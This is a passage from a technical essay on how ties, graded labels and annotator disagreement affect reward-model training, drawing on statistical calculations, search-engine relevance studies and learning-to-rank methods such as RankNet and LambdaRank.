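A smaller upper limit on the error doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference between the two complexities, which could be zero. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so the complexity may be too high on both scales for the limit to be useful. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data, every scale gives each model the same expected loss. Under the assumption, then, finer labels can reduce the amount of data needed but cannot change what the reward model eventually learns.

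The averaging assumption is a bigger concern. For a form with a tie option, it requires that people who mark a tie would split evenly if they had to choose. Suppose instead that annotators mark ties to avoid committing themselves, and that on the 80% pair only 30% mark A as better while 70% mark a tie. The average label is then 0.65, so the loss is lowest at d = 0.62 instead of the correct 1.39. These labels have a variance of only 0.05, but collecting more of them does not remove the error of 0.15 in their average. With five or more labels for the pair, the average of binary labels has a lower expected squared error.

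Annotators may also use the same grade to mean different things. Galton's contestants all guessed in pounds, but "slightly better" has no fixed meaning. If one annotator uses it when 60% of people would agree and another when 90% would, a soft label of 0.75 is wrong for both. Their errors might cancel out over a large dataset, but only by luck. The paper's experiments cannot show whether this happens, because their simulated labels satisfy the assumption by construction.

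Ordinal regression copes better with labels that are off by one grade, because it learns the thresholds between grades. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted up to 100% of their training labels by one grade. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs for reward models, stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. But their method learns one set of thresholds for the whole dataset, so it cannot correct for annotators who set them differently from one another.

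### What a tie reveals about the size of a gap

A tie is a less noisy vote in the averaging argument, but the Rao–Kupper model gives it its own probability as a third outcome. This makes it possible to calculate what a tie contributes to an estimate of d.

Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. It is high when a small change in the quantity would noticeably change the probabilities of the outcomes. For d, the formula is

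I(d) = sum over outcomes of P′² / P

where P is the probability of an outcome and P′ is its slope, the rate at which it changes with d. Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, prove that this sum determines the precision of estimated scores in a broad class of models, including Rao–Kupper and Davidson. With n labels for a pair, the standard error of the estimated d is about 1/√(n · I).

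The figures below are an original calculation from this formula, using the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3. At d = 0, A wins 25% of the time, B wins 25% and 50% are ties. The slopes of these probabilities are 0.1875, −0.1875 and 0, so the information is 2 × 0.1875² / 0.25 = 0.28. If a coin flip decides every tie, each response wins half the time and the slopes for A and B stay the same, so the information is 2 × 0.1875² / 0.5 = 0.14.

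| Treatment of ties | Information per collected pair, d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as a third outcome | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.049 |
| Averaged as half-labels | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.046 |
| Broken at random | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.027 |
| Discarded | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

The row for half-labels gives the equivalent figure for an estimate based on the average label. All the rows are for a developer who knows ν and corrects for the distortions that random tie-breaking, half-labels and discarding cause.

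When the responses are equally good (d = 0), discarding ties loses no information about d, even though it removes half the data. The tie rate peaks at d = 0, so a small change in d barely affects it, and a tie does not show which response is better. Breaking ties at random is worse than discarding them here, because it mixes random labels with real judgments.

At d = 2, ties supply more than half of the information. A tie doesn't show which response is better, but the tie rate depends on the size of the gap, falling from 25% at d = 2 to 5% at d = 4. Without ties, a developer has to infer the gap from how often B wins, which is only 4% of the time at d = 2 and 0.6% at d = 4. Estimating a difference of 2 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 120 labels with ties kept, 130 with half-labels, 230 with ties broken at random and 400 with ties discarded.

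The half-label loses surprisingly little of the information in the annotators' labels, only about 5% at d = 2. However, it is known to shrink differences unevenly under Rao–Kupper, and adding more labels does not remove this bias.

These results depend partly on the tie model. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, the information at d = 2 is 0.098 with ties kept, 0.064 with ties discarded and 0.049 with ties broken at random, so discarding ties preserves more information than random tie-breaking under this model. Half-labels preserve the full 0.098. A developer who doesn't know which model describes the annotators loses little information by using half-labels but could lose a lot by discarding ties.

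A simulation in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) produced a similar result. The simulated observers chose "no preference" when the difference was below a threshold, and the analysis gave each side half a vote. Offering this option narrowed the confidence intervals but introduced a bias that only an explicit model of ties could remove. The guide's software had no such model, so the guide advised against offering the option.

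### What no number of comparisons can identify

So far, the benefit of a richer label has been that less data is needed. With enough binary labels, the rate at which annotators disagree also shows how much better one response is than the other. But if annotators never made mistakes, the better response would win every time, and binary labels would show only which response was better.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study this case in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, with unlimited and error-free comparisons. They assume that a language model already has a set of strategies for answering questions and that further training determines when it uses each one. The model cannot tell all questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

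The numbers in the table below follow the pattern of their example. A model must use one strategy for three questions, and the table shows how good each answer would be.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it is good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, if it is poor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Whether C is good or poor, it comes second on every question, behind A on the first two and behind B on the third. Every binary label is therefore the same in both cases, but the developer should choose C if it is good and A if it is poor. Standard training on human feedback picks A both times because it amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores a strategy by how many rivals it beats. Graded labels would distinguish the two cases, because they would record that a good C is slightly worse than A on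 two questions and much better on the third.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem can arise for any training method and any starting model. For each combination, some way of valuing the responses makes the trained model fall short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often developers come near it. The result also depends on the model being unable to tell questions apart. If it could recognize each of the three questions, it would use A, A and B respectively, and binary labels would be enough.

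The authors think the problem affects reasoning in particular. A model that stops to check and correct its work may do well across many problems, but its answers look needlessly long on any problem it would have solved anyway. When they had Gemini 2.0 Pro annotate pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, it preferred the answer without backtracking in most cases.

Noisy choices do not always solve the problem. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, a response's chance of winning is proportional to its value. If the two responses to one question are worth 0.9 and 0.3, and the two responses to another are worth 0.09 and 0.03, the better response wins 75% of the time in both cases, so the labels cannot show that the first question matters ten times as much. In this version, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

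The paper suggests that developers could tell annotators to mark a tie unless one response is significantly better, but this works only where a rough division into success and failure is enough. Its more promising suggestion is to collect a few judgments of magnitude alongside the comparisons. A result from voting theory shows that the shortfall stays below a fixed factor if the number of these judgments is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

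*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter proof. Suppose two language models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one. In the paper's example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error and the other has better spelling and style. Two developers agree on which responses are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical binary labels but want different models, so no algorithm given only those labels can satisfy both. Win rates don't help, since nearly everyone would choose the better response on both prompts.

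Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary grades are not enough either, because a score of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as 1 out of 5. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators estimated that this took 6–10% longer than giving a binary label. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained on such amounts leads to the preferred policy, given enough data and assuming that value is proportional to money. The amounts were hypothetical, however, because nobody had to pay. Even without exact proportions, ordinary grades would correct the worst misjudgment if they marked the better response as "much better" in the pair with the medical error and "slightly better" in the pair with the spelling mistake.

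Even precise grades leave each prompt's zero point arbitrary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that when a reward model also learns how uncertain each score is, the scale is arbitrary too, because doubling all scores and uncertainties changes none of the predicted comparisons. The paper solves both problems by adding judgments of single responses against two fixed levels of quality.

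Differences between people create another limit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, with their own values between 0 and 1 for each response. Suppose 70% of users prefer A by 0.2 and choose it 73% of the time, while 30% prefer B by the full 1 and choose it 99% of the time. A then wins 51% of the comparisons, although B's average value is 0.16 higher. The minority's preference is five times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their votes only about twice as far from an even split. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that at this level of noise, with one comparison per user, there are populations for which the best policy's average value is about 2.5 times that of the policy any method would find.

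Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators who overlook things. The log-odds of choosing response A over response B equal a default habit plus the product of the true difference between the responses and the annotator's attention to that pair. A 50–50 split can therefore mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Fisher information shrinks with the square of attention, so inattention greatly increases the number of labels needed. When the true difference is 2, identifying the better response with an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 2 labels at full attention and at least 82 at a tenth of full attention.

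Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model that has unlimited data. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right about every pair. But annotators notice the difference between B and C far more easily, so the log-odds of preferring the better response are 2 for that pair and 0.4 for each of the other two. A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs ranks B above A.

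Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 non-tied votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Inconsistencies that no single set of scores can explain made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The effect is small, and combining votes from different people and prompts could also cause it.

A tie option would not reveal a flaw that the annotator misses. An annotator who overlooks a factual error in one response can honestly mark the two responses as equal, and a loss that uses ties then pulls the responses' scores together.

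## How consistently people give grades and ties

Much of the theory depends on whether two annotators mean the same thing by "slightly better" and whether a tie means that the responses are equal. Researchers can check this by giving the same items to several people. Search engine research has the longest record of such checks. Its annotators, called assessors, usually judge how relevant a document is to a query.

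### Raw agreement, overlap and kappa

Two assessors can agree about most documents and still disagree about most of the relevant ones. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) gives average figures for two people who judged the same documents for TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Scaled to 1,000 documents, the figures are:

| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant |
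|---|---|---|
| First assessor: relevant | 42 | 40 |
| First assessor: not relevant | 48 | 870 |

Raw agreement is 91%, because the two people gave the same label to 912 documents. Nearly all of these are documents that neither person found relevant, which are plentiful and often easy to reject. Overlap excludes them by dividing the 42 documents that both people found relevant by the 130 that at least one did, which gives 0.32.

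Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. The first assessor marked 8.2% of the documents as relevant and the second 9.0%. Two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would agree on 84.3% of documents, so

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.912 − 0.843) / (1 − 0.843) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people.

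On a graded scale, plain kappa counts any mismatch as complete disagreement, even "better" against "slightly better". Weighted kappa usually weights mismatches by squared distance, so a three-grade difference counts nine times as much as a one-grade difference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance between two people's labels to the average expected by chance.

### Why search rankings survive disagreement

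In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether disagreement between assessors undermines comparisons of search systems. For each of 48 search topics, the person who wrote the topic judged its documents first, and two other assessors then re-judged them. If a topic had more than 200 relevant or more than 200 irrelevant documents, the two assessors judged a random sample of 200 from that group.

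The overlap with the original assessor was 0.42 for one set of new judgments and 0.49 for the other. These figures are too high because the samples included 91% of the documents that the original assessor had found relevant but only 14% of the rest. The samples therefore missed many documents that only the new assessor would have found relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates the overlap on the full set at 0.30 and 0.35.

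Voorhees then ranked the search systems using different combinations of the judgments and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.938, according to NIST, so about 97% of pairs kept their order.

Both results can be true because a change of assessor affects all the systems in much the same way. Suppose the first assessor finds 60% of system X's results relevant and 50% of system Y's. The second assessor accepts half of those documents and a tenth of those the first rejected. X's score falls to 34% and Y's to 30%, so X is still ahead, even though the overlap between the two assessors is only about 0.46. Voorhees writes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the "absolute score changes when assessor changes", but that the comparison almost always comes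 out the same.

The argument holds only if each score averages over many documents and the assessors' differences are unrelated to which system found the document. Without the averaging, the stability disappears. *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that assessors often disagreed about the single best page for a query, and that evaluations based on that page varied widely from one assessor to another.

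A reward model also benefits from averaging because it learns from thousands of pairs. But the policy is then trained on the model's scores for individual responses, so the accuracy of each score matters. Averaging doesn't remove a taste that many annotators share, such as a liking for long answers.

### Four grades against two

Voorhees's assessors chose between two labels. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise with four: non-relevant, related, highly relevant and perfectly relevant. Eight search researchers re-judged documents for the 43 queries of a 2019 TREC test, with two researchers per query. Parry and colleagues then merged the four grades into two and measured agreement again. The table shows the range of agreement across four groups of queries.

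| Assessors compared | Matching labels, four grades | Matching labels, two grades | Cohen's kappa, four grades | Cohen's kappa, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and new | 0.11–0.19 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.11–0.19 | 0.28–0.31 |
| New only | 0.42–0.63 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.34–0.47 |

Parry and colleagues call the first measure overlap but define it as matching judgments divided by all judgments, which is closer to raw agreement. Merging grades can raise this number but not lower it, because two people who chose the same grade still match afterwards. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, although unweighted kappa counts close grades on the longer scale as full disagreements.

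The binary labels in this study came from the four-grade labels, so the grades contain all the information in the binary labels, and lower agreement on the grades does not make them worse labels. The low kappa is a reason to distrust the extra detail in any one person's grade. It would be a reason to collect binary labels instead only if asking for grades made people worse at the binary decision, which the study did not test.

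Some of the disagreement arose because people set the boundaries between grades differently. In a pilot on ten queries, the original assessors had given the top grade to 1.5% of documents and the second-highest to 30.8%. The new assessors gave those grades to 11.8% and 10.8%, and said they were unsure what separated a relevant text from a highly relevant one. A single set of learned thresholds would fit neither group well.

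Other disagreements were about what the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined somebody who wanted to know how a sibling's speech would be affected. The other rejected nearly every document, imagining a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions. Fleiss' kappa for that query was 0.06.

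The ranking of systems again stayed fairly similar, with a tau of 0.897. Systems based on large language models moved the most, and some that used GPT-4o fell significantly. The researchers also treated the new assessors as a search system, ranking documents by the average of their grades. This human ranking scored 0.81 against the original labels on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1. The best automatic systems already score 0.78–0.80, so a system that did much better would probably be fitting one assessor's opinions.

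Language models used as annotators also agree less with human labels when there are more grades. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which a model's kappa with human labels was 0.4–0.5 on two grades and 0.3–0.4 on four.

Developers can measure how much a grade is worth by having two people label the same items. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) uses a limited set of documents, each judged by two people, to estimate for each grade the probability that a random user would find the document relevant. This probability is a soft label estimated from data, whereas Cohere and others choose such targets by hand. A developer could have a few thousand response pairs labelled twice and estimate how often the second annotator prefers the response that the first called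 "slightly better".

### Comparing two pages or grading each one

Preference labels come from comparisons, while most search grades come from judging one document at a time. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) tried both on the same web pages in *Here or There*. Six Microsoft employees judged results for 51 queries by giving single pages one of five grades, by choosing between two pages, and by choosing between two pages with the option to say they "definitely" preferred one. Neither comparison form had a tie option, though assessors could reject a page as bad.

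The middle grades were unreliable. When one assessor called a page "good", a second did so only 29% of the time and was more likely to call it "fair". When assessors chose directly between two pages, a second assessor picked the same page about 76% of the time. Inferring each assessor's choice from their grades, with a coin flip when the grades were equal, gave only 66% agreement. Choosing between two pages was also faster, taking a median of 2.9 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for a grade.

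That ten-point gap depends on the coin flips used for pairs with equal grades. Direct choices would still have come out ahead if assessors had agreed on 70% of those pairs, but grades would have come out ahead if they had agreed on more than 80%.

A "definitely" label indicated a more reliable preference, even though assessors seldom gave it to the same pairs. They used it in about 8% of judgments, and a second assessor repeated it only 13–25% of the time, which led the researchers to call its use inconsistent. But the second assessor preferred the same page, at either strength, 84% of the time after a "definitely" and 72% of the time after an ordinary preference. For a reward model, this agreement matters more than exact repetition of the label, because a stronger label should produce a larger reward difference on average.

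### Agreement about model responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of chatbot responses on the −3 to +3 scale, without 0. Weighted kappa on the raw labels was 0.489, which the researchers describe as moderate.

The researchers then cleaned the data using rules that *HelpSteer3-Preference* later reused. They kept each pair's three closest labels and dropped the 10% of pairs where these spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, whose average label rounded to 0, raised it to 0.878. The researchers took this as a sign of good reliability, and reward models trained on the cleaned data did well on public tests.

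Most of that increase follows from the cleaning itself. If three annotators chose at random among the six labels, only 28% of pairs would pass the two-point test. Weighted kappa on those pairs, with distance measured on the −3 to +3 scale, would still be 0.83, and 0.86 after removing pairs whose average label is near zero. The cleaned kappa of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence of agreement. The raw kappa of 0.489 and the small share of pairs that failed the test are better evidence, although a pair with five labels passes more easily than one with three.

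The cleaning also removes pairs with labels such as −1, −1 and +1, which one would expect from people who see little difference and have no way to say so.

People sometimes agree more when they judge items singly than when they compare them. For *SoliReward*, a study of reward models for generated video, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five people label the same data in two ways. Raw agreement was 77% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 when the labelers marked single videos as pass or fail, but 55% and 0.35 when they compared two videos.

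The gap in raw agreement exaggerates the difference in consistency because, working backwards from the two kappas, chance alone would produce 55% agreement on pass/fail labels and only 30% on comparisons. Chance agreement can be that low only with at least four possible answers, so the comparison form must have offered more than "left", "right" and "tie". The kappas, which correct for chance, still differ, but one is for a two-way choice about a single video and the other is for a finer choice about a pair.

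This helps reconcile the result with the search study, where people agreed more on comparisons than on grades. In both cases, agreement was higher for the form with fewer possible answers. Pass/fail labels also carry less information, since they cannot show which of two passing videos is better. A developer who chose the form with the highest agreement would end up asking very easy questions.

### What a middle label can mean

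People may mark two responses as equal because they have no preference, or because they can't tell which is better, for example when both contain a proof they can't follow. A dataset may also record a middle value that nobody chose, because firm preferences on opposite sides cancelled out when averaged. Researchers can distinguish these cases using repeated judgments, but not from a single label or an average of several.

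| What lies behind the middle value | Labels from several people | The same person, asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Mostly ties | Marks a tie again |
| Uncertainty | Ties and weak preferences on both sides | May switch sides |
| Split opinion | Firm preferences on both sides | Usually keeps to the same side |

The half-label pulls the two scores together whether the tie comes from indifference, uncertainty or a split among annotators. That is right for indifference. For uncertainty, it may erase a real difference that an expert, or the same annotator with more time, would have found. For a split, equal scores describe the average annotator correctly but hide that each response displeases about half the users. A third response might suit everyone, or asking the user a question might show which response they want.

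Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could mark ties. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response separately, and the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other.

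To find out why annotators disagreed, three of the researchers read 50 pairs from each dataset on which annotators were divided. A disagreement could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether the 356-word or the 53-word answer was better. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Many disagreements would therefore remain even if every annotator were careful.

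Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge also treats agreed ties and divided pairs differently. When allowed to declare ties, it picked a winner in 43% of the MultiPref pairs that most people had marked as ties, but in 74% of the divided pairs, almost exactly the rate for pairs on which people agreed. Similarly, the reward differences from ordinary reward models were no better than chance at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote.

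The researchers' alternative predicts an average score and a variance for each response. A difference between two responses' scores counts as a tie if it is between −0.5 and 0.5, as a slight preference up to 1.5, and as a significant preference beyond that. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the share that annotators gave. This resembles ordinal regression with fixed thresholds, except that the noise can vary between responses. On MultiPref, given one pair on which annotators disagreed and one on which they agreed, the model correctly identified which was which about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. The two models predicted preferences equally accurately. The labels therefore contain some information about disagreement that a single score discards, but the model recovers only a little of it.

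How much of the remaining disagreement is uncertainty depends on the task. Demeester and colleagues reported that, on one set of web searches, different assessors disagreed with one another much more than single assessors disagreed with themselves, which suggests differences of opinion. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people judging how a chatbot should use its memory of a user often reversed their own earlier choices.

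Better labeling forms can prevent some of the confusion about ties. Christiano and colleagues used a form that separated ties from pairs that a person could not compare, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* had an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Neither form could show whether people disagreed about a pair, because that requires several people to judge the same pair and the developer to keep their individual labels.

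### Whether to force a choice

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to stop annotators "sitting-on-the-fence" and make them look harder at small differences. Items with the same rating can still differ in this way. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, describe a TREC question about which foods are high in iron, for which assessors had given 55 passages the top grade. One passage lists nine kinds of food, while another is about broccolini and mentions iron among several other nutrients. Either could pass as a good answer when read alone, but the first is plainly better when the two are read side by side.

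This is a strong argument for comparing responses but a weaker one for removing the tie option. The two passages tied only because assessors graded them separately. An assessor who saw them together could have marked the list as better even if the form allowed ties.

Forcing a choice can also create disagreement where none exists. Carterette and colleagues left duplicate pages in their study when the web addresses differed, because an address sometimes helped to show relevance. When it didn't, assessors still had to pick one of two identical pages, and the researchers expected this to cause some of the disagreement they measured. Lian and colleagues raise the same problem with video comparisons, but add that a tie option doesn't fully solve it, because it is hard to give annotators a standard rule for when two videos are equal.

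*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. This could be evidence that forced choices are meaningful, but annotators who saw no difference could produce a similar number by choosing at random between "slightly better" for one response and for the other. Three such annotators would all agree 25% of the time, and otherwise the average would round to 0. With four, the rule of keeping the three closest labels produces a preference whenever at least three match, which would happen 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always match, so there would always be a preference. Each pair had three to five annotators, so the 45.5% could include many real preferences or hardly any.

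Weighted kappa was 0.268 on MultiPref, which allowed ties, and 0.489 on the raw labels of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which did not. The two projects also used different prompts, scales and annotators, so this comparison can't show whether allowing ties affects agreement.

A better test would take pairs that one group had marked as ties and make a second group choose. The test would have to be large, because if each person picks the better response 60% of the time, two people agree only 52% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for chance in a small study. A majority of five such people would be right 68% of the time, so the forced choices would still be useful for training a reward model on many of them. The harm comes from recording them as ordinary wins. To avoid this, annotators could mark a tie and then say which response they lean towards.

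## What search engine research found about graded labels

Search engine developers trained on graded labels long before language model developers did. Their model, called a ranker, scores each page for a query, much as a reward model scores each response to a prompt. The search engine lists the pages in order of score. Since 2005, some rankers have learned from pairs of pages with the same loss that reward models use, so search researchers had to deal with degrees of preference and ties first.

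### Relevance grades and nDCG

A relevance grade is a label on one page for one query, often on a five-level scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfect). Suppose someone searches for "how long to boil an egg". A guide with times for soft and hard eggs gets a 3. A forum thread that mentions eight minutes in passing gets a 1, and so does a shop page for egg timers with a short tip at the bottom.

To score a ranked list, researchers commonly use nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen introduced in the early 2000s. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives its usual form. For each position i in the list, take the grade g of the page there, and add up

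(2^g − 1) / log₂(1 + i)

nDCG divides each page's gain by a discount that grows down the list, because readers pay less attention to lower results. It then adds up these values and divides the total by the total for the best possible order, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Researchers often count only the top of the list, such as the first ten positions in nDCG@10.

The egg pages have gains of 7, 1 and 1, and the discounts for the three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2. The best order puts the guide first and sums to 7 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 8.13. If the ranker lists the thread, the shop page and then the guide, the sum is 1 + 0.63 + 3.5 = 5.13 and nDCG is 0.63. Swapping the guide with the thread raises nDCG by 0.37, to 1. Swapping the guide with the shop page raises it by 0.10, and swapping the thread with the shop page doesn't change it.

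These numbers depend on the gains, which researchers choose by hand, just as developers choose margins for preference labels. Under the formula above, a grade-3 page counts as much as seven grade-1 pages in the same position. If the gain were equal to the grade, moving the guide to the top would be worth 0.24 instead of 0.37. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, by Burges, Ragno and Le, used gains of 0, 3, 7, 15 and 31 for five grades. With those gains, the move would be worth 0.33.

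Another measure, expected reciprocal rank, converts each grade g into the probability that the page satisfies the reader. On a five-level scale, this probability is (2^g − 1)/16, which is 44% for the guide and 6% for the thread. An imagined reader goes down the list and stops at the first satisfying page, and the score is the average of 1 divided by that page's position. Moving the guide to the top raises the score from 0.22 to 0.47. Unlike in nDCG, a page's contribution depends on the pages above it, because a reader satisfied by one of them stops before reaching it.

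### RankNet turns grades into pairs

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a neural network that learns from pairs of pages for the same query. It uses the soft-label loss, where d is now the difference between the two pages' scores. The target probability that the higher-graded page ranks above the other is 1. When the grades are equal, the target can be ½, which is the half-label.

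RankNet's target for a pair of pages doesn't depend on how far apart their grades are. The target is the same whether an irrelevant page is paired with a perfect page or a barely relevant one. But some information about degree survives, because each page appears in many pairs. Suppose a query has five pages with grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model scores them all equally. Each of the ten pairs pushes its better page up by 0.5 and its worse page down by 0.5. The grade-4 page is the better page in all four of its pairs, so its total push is +2. The grade-3 page gets +1, and the pages with grades 2, 1 and 0 get 0, −1 and −2. Binary labels on the same ten pairs would have produced the same pushes.

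The paper also proves that confidence increases along a chain of preferences. If page X should beat page Y with probability 75%, and Y should beat Z with probability 75%, then X should beat Z with probability 90%, because the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9 to 1). The targets for neighbouring pages in an ordering therefore determine the targets for all the other pairs. The researchers used only targets of 0 and 1 in most of their experiments, but they suggested estimating the probabilities by asking several people about each pair.

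A preference dataset with two responses per prompt has no such chains, so the reward model can learn that one response was much better than the other only from the label itself or from similar pairs for other prompts.

### LambdaRank weights each pair by what a swap would change

RankNet is trained to reduce the number of pairs in the wrong order, wherever they are in the list. Burges, Ragno and Le point out that this can conflict with what readers want. Suppose only two of 20 pages are relevant, and a ranker puts one at the top and the other at the bottom. The lower one has 18 irrelevant pages above it, so 18 pairs are in the wrong order. If training moves the relevant pages to positions 2 and 3, only two pairs are wrong, but the top result is now irrelevant and nDCG falls from 0.75 to 0.69.

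Training can't follow the slope of nDCG directly. A small change in a score usually leaves the order as it was, so the slope is zero, and when two pages do change places nDCG jumps. LambdaRank, the method that Burges, Ragno and Le propose, avoids the problem by specifying the push on each pair without first writing down a loss. They tried ten rules and kept the one that worked best on web search data:

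push = (change in nDCG if the two pages swapped places) × σ(−d)

Here d is the score of the higher-graded page minus the score of the other, and the change in nDCG is an absolute value. The factor σ(−d) is the push from RankNet. The other factor, the change in nDCG, depends on how far apart the two grades are and where the pages sit in the list. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Model Adaptation via Model Interpolation and Boosting for Web Search Ranking*, explain that placing an irrelevant page above a highly relevant one is a worse error than placing it above a moderately relevant one. When two pages have the same grade, swapping them doesn't change nDCG, so the push is zero and the pair has no effect on training.

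The table applies this to the egg pages, assuming the ranker currently scores the thread 2, the shop page 1 and the guide 0. Each figure is the sum of the pushes from all the page's pairs.

| Page | RankNet, equal grades left out | RankNet, equal grades as half-labels | LambdaRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread (grade 1, score 2) | −0.88 | −1.11 | −0.32 |
| Shop page (grade 1, score 1) | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
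| Guide (grade 3, score 0) | +1.61 | +1.61 | +0.40 |

RankNet pushes the thread and the shop page down about equally hard. Under LambdaRank, 82% of the guide's upward push comes from its pair with the thread, which occupies the position that matters most. The smaller totals are unimportant because a developer can raise the learning rate. The half-label adds a pull of 0.23 between the thread and the shop page, although their order does not affect nDCG.

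LambdaRank's weights change whenever the order of the pages changes, so no simple formula describes a loss with these gradients. Burges describes an experiment to check whether the method still reaches a peak of nDCG. After training, the researchers nudge the model's parameters in random directions and see whether nDCG falls. If it falls in all 459 directions they try, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it.

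LambdaLoss is a later version of LambdaRank that researchers have since applied to language models. According to *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023), it gives LambdaRank's idea a sound theoretical basis. The form used in that paper sums over pairs in which one page has a higher grade than the other, so it also leaves out pairs with equal grades.

### What a binary cut-off removes

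To turn grades into binary labels, a researcher picks a cut-off and calls everything at or above it relevant. A cut-off at grade 1 makes all three egg pages relevant, so every order has an nDCG of 1 and LambdaRank learns nothing from the query. A cut-off at grade 2 leaves only the guide relevant. LambdaRank still learns to move the guide up, but the size of the update changes, because moving the guide to the top now raises nDCG by 0.50 instead of 0.37. The gain is different because the other two pages no longer contribute to the score.

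With three different grades, either cut-off erases the difference between two of them. For example, an omelette recipe graded 0 could replace the shop page, and the ranker could list the recipe first, then the thread, then the guide, which is the worst possible order. The table shows how much each swap would change nDCG.

| Pages that swap | All grades | Cut-off at grade 1 | Cut-off at grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
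| Guide (3) and recipe (0) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Guide (3) and thread (1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Thread (1) and recipe (0) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0 |

The low cut-off gives an excellent page and a barely relevant one the same label. It also makes the thread's lead over the omelette recipe almost five times as important. The high cut-off keeps the guide's lead over both but gives the thread and the recipe the same label.

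How much this matters in practice depends on how common each grade is. Yan and colleagues report the shares of the five grades in three public datasets, Web30K, Yahoo and Istella. The figures below are original estimates, based on those shares, of how many pairs have equal grades and how many ordered pairs (those with different grades) would still be ordered after a cut-off. The estimates assume that pages are drawn at random from the whole dataset, but real pairs share a query, so the true shares will differ somewhat.

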